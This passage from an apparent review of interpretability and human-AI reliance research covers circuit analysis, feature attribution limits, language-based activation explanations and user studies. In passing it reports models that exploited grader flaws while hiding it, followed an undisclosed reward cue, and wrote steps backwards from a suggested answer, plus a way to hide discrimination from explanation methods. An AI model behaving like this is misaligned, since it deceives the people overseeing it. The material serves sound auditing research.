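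Flexible search methods make this worse. Some use training to find the directions in which a network supposedly stores an algorithm's variables. Critics of one such method argued that its interventions can make the network behave as the algorithm predicts by activating pathways that are normally dormant. Defenders replied that the account still lets people predict and control the model. That defence holds only for the kinds of input on which someone has tested the account, because a search with many parameters can overfit its sample.

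### Information, use and role

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare these difficulties with older ones in neuroscience. Researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, a probe may find information that a model doesn't use.

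An intervention can show that a part affects the output without showing what the part does. When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but the song recovers if they permanently destroy the region. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden change also disrupts other circuits, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself does.

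Language models can show self-repair, in which later parts compensate when researchers disable earlier ones. Wang and colleagues disabled all of GPT-2's name mover heads at once, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%. They then found eight "backup" heads that had taken over the work. Someone who saw only the small drop might have concluded that the name movers were unimportant. The amount of self-repair also varies with the input, so the effect of disabling a part on one set of sentences is weak evidence of how much that part matters on another.

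Hu and colleagues recommend combining interventions to find out how parts depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area in one half of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, it didn't recover before the planning period ended, which showed that each half can restore the other. Wang and colleagues tried a broader test on GPT-2 by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model. The two should have stayed similar, but for the worst sets of heads they differed by up to 87% of the original lead, so the circuit was evidently missing parts that the model can use.

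### Whether the algorithm stays the same while its parts change

Defenders of general accounts can reply that the algorithm matters more than the components that carry it out. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components changed. If that is typical, a general account could still hold when the model uses different circuits for different prompts, because those circuits may all carry out the same algorithm.

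Some evidence suggests that a model's circuits for different prompts share a stable core. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that 30–50% of the connections in circuits for single prompts also appear in the circuit averaged over the task. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), circuits for the same concept differed at the edges from prompt to prompt but shared a core of features. This core was clearest for toxicity and sentiment and weaker for reasoning.

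Other evidence suggests that the core is small. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compares 330 circuits found for one task in GPT-2 small using varying data and search settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them, so the searches were far from random. But seven connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

The parts of a circuit that recur across prompts may also have little to do with the task. Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five newer models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* When they built circuits from whole attention heads and perceptron blocks, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the prompts for that task. But disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. The recurring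 parts were mostly general-purpose. Circuits built from single units were specific to their tasks, but their recurring share was only 3.9%.

Li and Subramani also compared two methods of finding circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one method's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuits found more than the choice of task did.

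These figures don't refute the reply, because they compare parts and the reply is about algorithms. A better test is a case where researchers know both the proposed algorithm and the model's behaviour on new inputs. The algorithm proposed for the bracket models, which finds the depth and then the latest bracket at that depth, should work at any nesting depth. But the trained models were right only about 75% of the time on sequences with deeper nesting than in training. The algorithm described the models' method well on familiar sequences but did not reliably predict how far that method would extend.

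In GPT-2, the three steps describe both name orders only because they leave out how the model finds the right name. Including that would require a separate version of the account for each order. Without it, the account varies less across inputs, but it comes close to restating the task and fails to predict the model's successes when both names occur twice.

The results of Huang and colleagues support the reply more, because checking for the price-comparing algorithm still helped to predict correct answers after the currency changed. A model can therefore keep using the same algorithm when the input changes, but the user needs evidence that it has done so in her case.

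*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing an account on altered inputs where the supposed mechanism would still work but likely shortcuts would fail. For GPT-2, one such input might be "Then, Jack, Tom and Kelly went to the garden. Jack and Tom gave a basketball to". The three steps give "Kelly", the only name that occurs once. A shortcut that picks the second name in the list would give "Tom".

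## Whether an explanation of one output shows that the output is right

A general account of how GPT-2 picks a name may fail on a sentence with new wording, but an explanation of its output on that sentence only has to hold for that one case. To rely on the output, a user still needs to know whether the explanation is faithful and whether the reasons it gives make the output right.

Even if every explanation were faithful, sensible reasons could lead to a wrong output and odd reasons to a right one.

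| Reasons | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Right | A model diagnoses flu from sneezing and a headache, and the patient has flu |
| Sensible | Wrong | It diagnoses flu from the same symptoms in another patient, who has a cold |
| Odd | Right | A model diagnoses arthritis from a hospital's tag on a knee X-ray, and the knee is arthritic |
| Odd | Wrong | It makes the same diagnosis from the same tag on a healthy knee |

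The two flu patients get the same explanation, and so do the two knees, so the explanation alone can't show which outputs are right. A doctor may know how often people with these symptoms have flu, and she knows that a tag has nothing to do with the state of a knee, but she can apply this knowledge only if the model used the reasons in the explanation.

### What attribution scores leave open

Someone who sees a high attribution score for income in a loan decision usually wants to know what would happen if the income were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular attribution methods can't reliably answer this. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, such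 as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values have both properties, as do integrated gradients, which add up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

Suppose the user wants to tell apart two ways the model might behave near the input, for example whether its output rises or falls with income. The theorem makes two assumptions:

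- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any of a rich set of functions. Whichever behaviour it has inside that range, it could have many different simple shapes outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Then any rule that decides between the two behaviours from the scores alone must satisfy

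specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest chance across all models with the second. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, which reaches the limit, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

Suppose, for example, that a model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan from her income alone, and the estimate is 60%. Completeness requires the score for income to equal the estimate minus the model's average output over the baseline. If that average is 50%, the score is 10 points, regardless of whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the estimate. The proof extends this to many features by showing that, however the model behaves near the input, one can change its behaviour elsewhere to produce any score.

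A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to judge whether the output was sensitive to a feature, and whether increasing or decreasing the feature would raise the output. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients, which measure how fast the output changes at the input itself, and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

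The scores behind these results may be calculated correctly, but they measure a difference from an average, and people read them as predictions about nearby changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing such changes directly, by altering the feature and rerunning the model many times. Their example has ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting when a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

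### Credit for inputs that had no influence

A score can also credit a feature that the model didn't use for the output in question. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, demonstrate this for Shapley values and LIME under ideal conditions, with independent features and exact calculations. Their simplest model has six inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and x₆ works as a switch:

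f(x) = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

The table works through one case in which the switch selects the first formula. The output is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

| Input | Value | Role in this output | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.2 | Added | 0.15 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | Added | 0.15 |
| x₃ | 0.8 | None | 0.20 |
| x₄ | 0 | None | 0 |
| x₅ | 0.5 | None | 0 |
| x₆ | −0.5 | Selects the formula | −0.10 |

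The input x₃ gets the highest score, although the output would be 0.4 whatever x₃ was. In half of the possible orders for adding the inputs, x₃ comes before x₆. The switch is then still unset, so the method averages over both formulas, and x₃ appears to add half of 0.8. In the other orders x₃ adds nothing, so its average is 0.2. Shapley's rule that an input which never makes a difference gets zero applies to x₅ but not to x₃, because x₃ does matter for other values of the inputs.

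The Shapley value compares this case with a typical one, where x₃ might have affected the result, so the score is not a faithful account of how the model produced this output.

To measure how often such errors occur, Amoukou and Brunel compared the inputs each method ranked highest, leaving out the switch, with the ones the model used. They report that the model above used 41% of the top inputs picked by Shapley values and 53% of those picked by LIME. The Shapley figure is hard to reconcile with the formula, because an unused input can outscore a used one only if it is more than three times as far from zero. That happens in one comparison in six, so exact scores should have done much better. The worked case is therefore firm evidence that the fault exists, but the experiment is weaker evidence of how common it is.

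Their alternative, R-LOCO (regional leave out covariates), explains regions instead of single points. For every example in a dataset, it measures how much worse the prediction becomes without each input. It then groups examples with similar results and gives a new example the average scores of the nearest group. In the switch model, when x₆ is below zero, predictions get worse without x₁, x₂ or x₆ but not without x₃ or x₄, so R-LOCO groups these examples together. R-LOCO scored 97% on this model and 67% on the hardest of three, which included products of inputs.

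The method works well only if the groups match the model's real regions. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if everything in a group uses the same formula, the unused formulas don't affect the scores for inputs other than the switch. If some members use a different formula, some of the error returns, in proportion to their share of the group. Grouping fails completely for another model they describe, which outputs x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative. Leaving out either input causes equally large errors in both regions, so the method can't tell them apart unless it also records the direction of each error.

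R-LOCO makes explanations more faithful by turning them into small general accounts, each covering one region of the input space. Like CohEx, it assigns a new input to the nearest group, however far away that group is.

### False statements in explanations made of words

Explanations in ordinary language can give a reason directly, but the reason may be invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text, produce false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training.

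They studied these errors using claims about the passage the model was reading, because anyone can check those against the passage. They had another language model extract the claims and judge them. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't name. Claims about themes were more often right than claims about details, and most of the false details were, as in this example, at least related to the topic.

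True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations for neighbouring words. Removing a true claim tended to worsen the reconstruction of the activations more than removing a false one did, but this difference varied too much to show whether any particular claim was true.

All these checks concern the passage, which the user can read for herself. She needs the explanation for its claims about the model's reasoning, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that their results don't extend to such claims. A language model writes the explanations, so it could infer a plausible reason that isn't in the activations.

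Interventions give more direct evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, edited related words to match, and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activations strongly enough, it stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

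In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and the resulting change in activations made odd answers much more common. A random change to the activations had less effect. This is better evidence than the couplet because the edit replaced only the supposed reason and didn't mention the answer it was meant to produce. But the model's behaviour in this test was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

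### When a model explains its own answer

A user can also ask a model how it reached an answer. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 had parallel paths, one computing the last digit exactly and others estimating the size of the sum. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked the model how it got 95, it instead described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model may have learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but learned its own way of doing them.

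Although the description is unfaithful, it shows that the output is right, because anyone who follows the schoolbook steps can see that 36 + 59 is 95, however the model got there. But a reader who has done this has checked the answer herself and is no longer relying on the model. The description also gives her no good reason to rely on the model's next answer. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so if she believed that the model used it, she might expect the model to add ten-digit numbers correctly too. The paths in the graph don't support that expectation.

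A model's written working can also be correct when its answer is wrong. In a failure that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call answer thrashing, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, in its working but kept giving 48 as its answer. A reader who checked only the working would have found nothing wrong.

An explanation is more dangerous when the model chooses the steps to fit the answer. Anthropic gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, together with a suggested answer. The attribution graph indicated that the model worked backwards from the suggestion to find intermediate results that led to it. The written steps looked like a calculation, so a user who couldn't calculate the cosine herself might have taken them as independent support for the suggestion. The graph is better evidence of how the model reached its answer,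 although Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Developers often use explanations to find out whether a model depends on a misleading cue, such as the tag on the X-ray. In published demonstrations, the researchers usually know the cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also help people who don't know the cue.

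They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each training set, they added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of only one class. They then added the cue to images that the trained model had put in other classes. They counted a model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of those images to the cue's class, and as normal if every cue moved fewer than 10%.

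When the researchers knew the cue and it was easy to see, feature attributions could confirm that a faulty model used it. They worked less well for the blurred background. To simulate a user who doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations that faulty and normal models gave for ordinary images. None of the methods they tested could conclusively reveal the fault this way, partly because a feature attribution can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The attributions also highlighted cues in images even when the model didn't depend on them.

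In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how strongly they would recommend a model for recognising dog breeds. Some saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. None of the explanations helped people detect the model's reliance on irrelevant cues unless they had been warned about possible cues. Even then, only one kind helped, and only when the cues were visible. That kind measures how much the model depends on a concept someone has chosen in advance, such as stripes, so it can't help a person who hasn't thought of the right concept.

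*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It also compares explanations from models that depend on a cue with those from models that don't. A difference shows that the explanations contain some information about the fault, but a user with only one model can't make the comparison.

In a newer test with much better tools, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could work out why a secretly trained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved oddly. The model's training documents described 52 invented flaws in its grader, and it learned to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. A tool that splits activations into separate features did not reliably help the agents, because it showed individual habits but not what they had in common.

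This is progress on finding unsuspected causes, but the investigators already had signs that something was wrong. The agents knew from their instructions that the model was misaligned, and they typically began by getting it to do something strange, such as putting chocolate in a recipe. The explanations then helped them connect the strange habit to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of such habits they found. The investigation of Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian also started from plainly odd outputs. Someone deciding whether to rely on a plausible output has no such clue.

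### Why novel inputs are the hard case

People judge a model's reasons by what they know about familiar cases. Suppose a model predicts that a new chemical compound is toxic, and a faithful explanation traces the prediction to a ring of atoms in the molecule. A chemist knows that this ring makes many other compounds toxic. If the new compound resembles those, the explanation gives her good grounds to accept the prediction. If it is unlike anything she has studied, she doesn't know whether the ring has the same effect there, which is what she was using the model to find out. A feature that chemists don't associate with toxicity would be no easier to judge, because the model's reliance on it could be a mistake or could reflect a regularity they haven't discovered.

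Addition is different because the rules of arithmetic apply to every pair of numbers. Haiku's method seems odd, but anyone can work out that a sum between 90 and 99 that ends in 5 must be 95. The user can judge this unfamiliar reason because her standard doesn't depend on familiar examples. Few questions that people ask AI models come with such a standard.

Faithful explanations are also harder to get for novel inputs. LIME and Shapley values depend on running the model on altered inputs, and *Local Explanations*, a set of lecture slides on interpretable machine learning, warns that these may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, an estimate of a Shapley value might combine one patient's pregnancy with another patient's age of 80, and the model's output for this impossible combination would still affect the score. If the original input is far from the training data, nearly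 all the altered copies may be too.

The slides describe how a developer could hide discrimination from an explanation method that relies on altered inputs. She builds a model that discriminates against some group on real inputs but switches to a harmless rule whenever an input looks artificial, so the explanation mostly reflects the harmless rule. Two checks can warn the user that an explanation is unreliable. The first is whether the altered inputs lie close to clusters of real data, and the second is whether similar inputs get similar explanations. On a novel input, however, the first check will often give a warning, and there may be no real examples nearby for the second.

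### Refusing an output and testing its explanation

Defenders of single-output explanations can accept much of this and reply that an explanation can be useful without proving the output right. If a doctor sees that a diagnosis of arthritis depends on the hospital's tag on the X-ray, she can refuse to act on the diagnosis because she knows that tags don't cause arthritis. She can do this for a novel X-ray as well as a familiar one.

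The reply is sound as long as the user takes the bad reason to mean that the model no longer supports the diagnosis, not that the knee is healthy. It is weaker when the reason is merely unfamiliar. Just as a teacher who rejected every sum done without carrying would reject some good methods, a user who rejects every output with an odd explanation will lose some correct ones. The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found add to this loss, because an explanation may highlight a tag that played no part in the output.

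Defenders also point out that one can test an explanation by intervention. A doctor who suspects that the model relied on the tag can cover the tag and run the model again. If the diagnosis changes, the tag probably mattered, unless the model is reacting to the unnatural patch that covers it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test, which doesn't require the attribution score to be accurate because the score is used only to choose what to test.

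Researchers with access to a model's activations can also test intermediate steps. Anthropic asked Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The attribution graph indicated that the model first identified Texas and then found its capital, Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model did use the state to find the answer. If Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, the model's answer must be right. But a user who knows only that Dallas is in Texas has to rely on the model for the capital, which is what she was trying to find out.

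## What people do with general and single-case explanations

A user who learns that Haiku reached "Austin" through the intermediate step "Texas" still has to decide whether to accept the answer, and may decide badly. Reliance is appropriate when people accept the model's right outputs and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

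### Why agreement is a poor measure

Many experiments record how often people agree with a model. Suppose three people each see 100 outputs, of which 80 are right.

| User | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Agreement with the model | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100% |
| B | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60% |
| C | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80% |

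Users A and B agree with the model equally often, but A makes no mistakes and B makes 40. User C agrees most often, by accepting every prediction. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) therefore separates agreement with right predictions from agreement with wrong ones.

Some experiments can't make this distinction. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, so a physician who accepted it without looking would have got a perfect score. Agreement also isn't the same as reliance, because a physician who examines an X-ray carefully may reach the same diagnosis as the model on her own.

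### Marked regions and typical images in chest X-rays

In an experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in 2024, 220 physicians in the United States diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system. The advice was correct for six and wrong for two. Each physician saw one of two kinds of explanation, chosen at random. "Local" explanations drew boxes around the regions of the X-ray that the diagnosis was based on. "Global" explanations showed a typical X-ray of the diagnosed condition beside the patient's, with a statement that the system had found them similar.

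The typical image was far from a general account of an algorithm. It suggested that the system compared X-rays with examples, but did not show how the system measured similarity or when the comparison worked. The image also changed with each case, so it was partly an explanation of a single output. There was no real algorithm to describe, because radiologists had written the advice and made both kinds of explanation.

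| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Marked regions | 92.8% | 19.0 s |
| Correct | Typical image | 85.3% | 22.7 s |
| Wrong | Marked regions | 23.6% | 19.6 s |
| Wrong | Typical image | 26.1% | 23.5 s |

When the advice was correct, physicians did better with marked regions than without them. Much of the difference came from two X-rays, one showing a rib fracture and the other a hiatus hernia. On the other six, physicians scored 96.6% with marked regions and 92.9% without. When the advice was wrong, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and there were few such cases.

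The researchers also calculated a "simple trust" score, which is high when a physician quickly adopts the advice. Marked regions raised this score whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret quick agreement as reliance without verification, and warn that it could increase overreliance. Marked regions may also make correct advice quicker to verify by showing the physician where to look, but that doesn't explain faster agreement with wrong advice.

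Even so, the accuracy figures, taken at face value, suggest that physicians diagnose more cases correctly with marked regions than with the other kind of explanation, as long as the advice is right more than a quarter of the time. The experiment can't show whether either kind is better than no explanation, because every physician saw an explanation.

Other medical studies give mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies of how explanations affect performance, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Whether explanations help may depend on the kind of error. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, feature attributions helped radiologists find mistakes about particular lesions in cancer scans, but not errors in the system's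 overall classification of the cancer's stage.

### Loan applications and job candidates

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people each accept or reject eight loan applications, with a small bonus for every correct decision. One group had no help. The others saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Most of them also saw one of four kinds of explanation.

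One kind of explanation gave Shapley values for the applicant's details. Another gave a rule from Anchors, a program that looks for conditions that almost guarantee the model's prediction, such as a good credit history together with an income above some amount. The rule came with its precision (how reliably the conditions predict the model's output) and its coverage (the share of applications that meet them). Such a rule resembles a small general explanation of the model that applies only to the cases meeting its conditions. It predicts the model's output but doesn't show whether that output is right.

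Shapley values did not significantly improve people's decisions. The model's confidence had a much clearer effect on what they did. The odds that they agreed with the model were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high. Confidence was a bad guide in this experiment, because the model was right on only two of the four high-confidence applications and on three of the four low-confidence ones. People had already practised on eight applications with the same mix and had learned the right answer after each.

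*The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which Cau and Spano also published in 2025, reports an experiment in which people screening job candidates could request explanations. Accuracy and overreliance did not differ significantly between the four kinds of explanation, which included explanations of single predictions and general information about the training data.

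In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), Cau and Spano then reanalysed data on 242 people from the two experiments. They compared feature scores for single cases with "model-centric" explanations. In the job task, the model-centric explanations described the model's general behaviour. In the loan task, they were the Anchors rules, each generated for a single application, so only the job task compared single-case with general explanations.

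In 1,066 decisions where the model was right, feature scores multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.46. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 59% of the time. But when the model is right, deciding correctly means agreeing with it, so this result doesn't show that feature scores made reliance more appropriate.

The reanalysis also considered people's need for cognition, a measure of how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, feature scores reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high need. Cau and Spano suggest that analytical people may have used the details to rationalise the model's answer.

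The evidence for this reversal is weak. It comes from 133 decisions, and a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time if there were no real effect. The reported overreliance rates range from 11% to 28%, but the statistical model behind them implies 62% to 81% for the job task, so at most the direction of the difference is informative. Neither original experiment found that need for cognition significantly affected accuracy.

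### Telling people about a model in general

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to imagine choosing image-recognition software for a company. Ninety-six saw only accuracy figures. The other 100 also saw a map of a whole collection of handwritten digits. Each image was a point marked as certain or uncertain, and a few of the images were shown as examples. Newen and colleagues call this map a global explanation. The map summarises where the model is uncertain but doesn't describe how the model recognises a digit.

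People who saw the maps rated two models with identical accuracy figures on a six-point scale, where lower numbers mean more trust. The model with fewer uncertain points averaged 2.9 and the other 3.5. The researchers count this as successful calibration, partly because they had trained the less certain model without a technique that usually helps models handle new data. But the same preference would mislead people about a model that is confidently wrong. The maps also didn't make people more satisfied with the explanation, or more trusting of it, than accuracy figures alone did. The experiment measured ratings, so it can't show whether people would have accepted the right outputs and rejected the wrong ones.

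A warning about a model's weaknesses is another kind of general information. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated 15 predictions about whether skin lesions were cancerous. One group first learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. This group rated individual predictions differently from people given the least information, but the effect on calibration depended on which measure of the model's performance the researchers used.

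Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the model's actual performance, and the introduction explained about another 3%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the model was right more often in some sets than in others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given identical ratings. For the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction explained 5.4%. The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but people never found out the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

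General and single-case explanations may also serve different purposes. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a study of 30 people who used a system that recommends research papers. Having both kinds of explanation did more than either kind alone to help them understand how the system could improve, and neither kind was better than the other. Nine people said they forgot the explanations of single recommendations or rarely used them, while only one said that about the general explanation. The study doesn't measure appropriate reliance, since a good recommendation is largely a matter of taste and the user can judge a paper by reading it.

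An earlier review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), describes a different pattern, in which people want to know how a system works while they are learning to use it, and why it handled a particular case as it did once they are using it. Experts who assessed explanations of refused loans in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) also preferred single-case explanations, which they found clearer and more intuitive. But their answers were much the same whether the refusal was based on a correct prediction or a wrong one. People's preferences are therefore weak evidence of which explanations help them catch errors. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives another reason for doubt, because explanations with examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret, yet people who saw them relied more on wrong recommendations.

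### Defendants younger than any in the training data

Few of these experiments tested novel inputs. The skin-lesion study came close, because each image had a score for how closely it matched the model's training data. But all the images came from the same collection as that data, and the main analysis compared trust with the model's accuracy, not with this score.

Liu and colleagues tested how people rely on models for cases unlike the training data. In two tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release before trial. The researchers trained the models only on defendants above a cutoff age of about 25, then tested them on younger defendants as well. In a third task, people identified a person's profession from a short biography, with models trained only on longer biographies. Each participant judged ten cases similar to the training data and ten that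 were not. The models were about 10 percentage points less accurate on the younger defendants and 7 points less accurate on the shorter biographies.

People agreed with the models less often about younger defendants, the unfamiliar cases, than about older ones, and they accepted fewer of the wrong predictions. With the model's help, they occasionally did slightly better than the model alone, which they tended not to do on familiar cases. When judging biographies, people agreed with the model more often on the unfamiliar cases, perhaps because the texts were shorter and they had less to judge by. So unfamiliar inputs can make people either more or less willing to accept a model's output.

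These inputs were new only to the models. The participants already knew something about young adults and could read a short biography, so they could check the models' predictions against what they knew. The results may not carry over to inputs that are also new to the user, such as an unfamiliar chemical compound.

This experiment also came closest to showing people a model's actual mechanism. The models were linear, so each prediction came from a weighted sum of the features. In the tasks about defendants, some participants saw the features with their weights and could change a defendant's details to see how the prediction changed. For a model with only seven input features, this is close to a complete general explanation.

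The help did not reliably improve people's decisions, although they found it more useful than people with fixed explanations found theirs. They were also more likely to focus on features such as age and race, less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the model, and more often wrong when they disagreed with the model.

This is a warning about how people use general accounts, but it doesn't test the main argument for them. That argument requires an algorithm that is sound on a stated domain, but these models were right about only two-thirds of the older defendants. A participant could have known exactly how a model made a prediction and still had no good reason to accept it.

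### Giving users an account that someone has verified

The "global" explanations in these experiments were typical images, maps of uncertainty, lists of weights and summaries of behaviour. None of the experiments gave people an account of an algorithm together with a domain on which it had been shown to be sound. Results with these explanations, good or poor, therefore don't show whether people would use a verified account well.

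General explanations may help most when people can't check an output themselves. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that adding them improved understanding and reduced excessive trust in some studies, but only added to people's workload in others. The benefits appeared in tasks such as predicting reoffending, where the link between the data and the prediction is hard to see. Studies that found no benefit used tasks in which people could check an explanation by reading a text. Liu and colleagues' results count against a simple version of this idea, because detailed information about the model did not reliably help people predict reoffending.

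*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* proposes the more demanding test of whether an explanation lets people predict what a system will do in given cases, including its failures. The faulty Pentium would suit such an experiment. Some participants could learn which divisors are at risk, while others see the working of each division. All of them would then have to accept or reject the chip's answers without enough time to do the division by hand. Some of the divisions would be unlike any they had practised on. The researchers would know every correct quotient, so they could count cases of overreliance and underreliance exactly.
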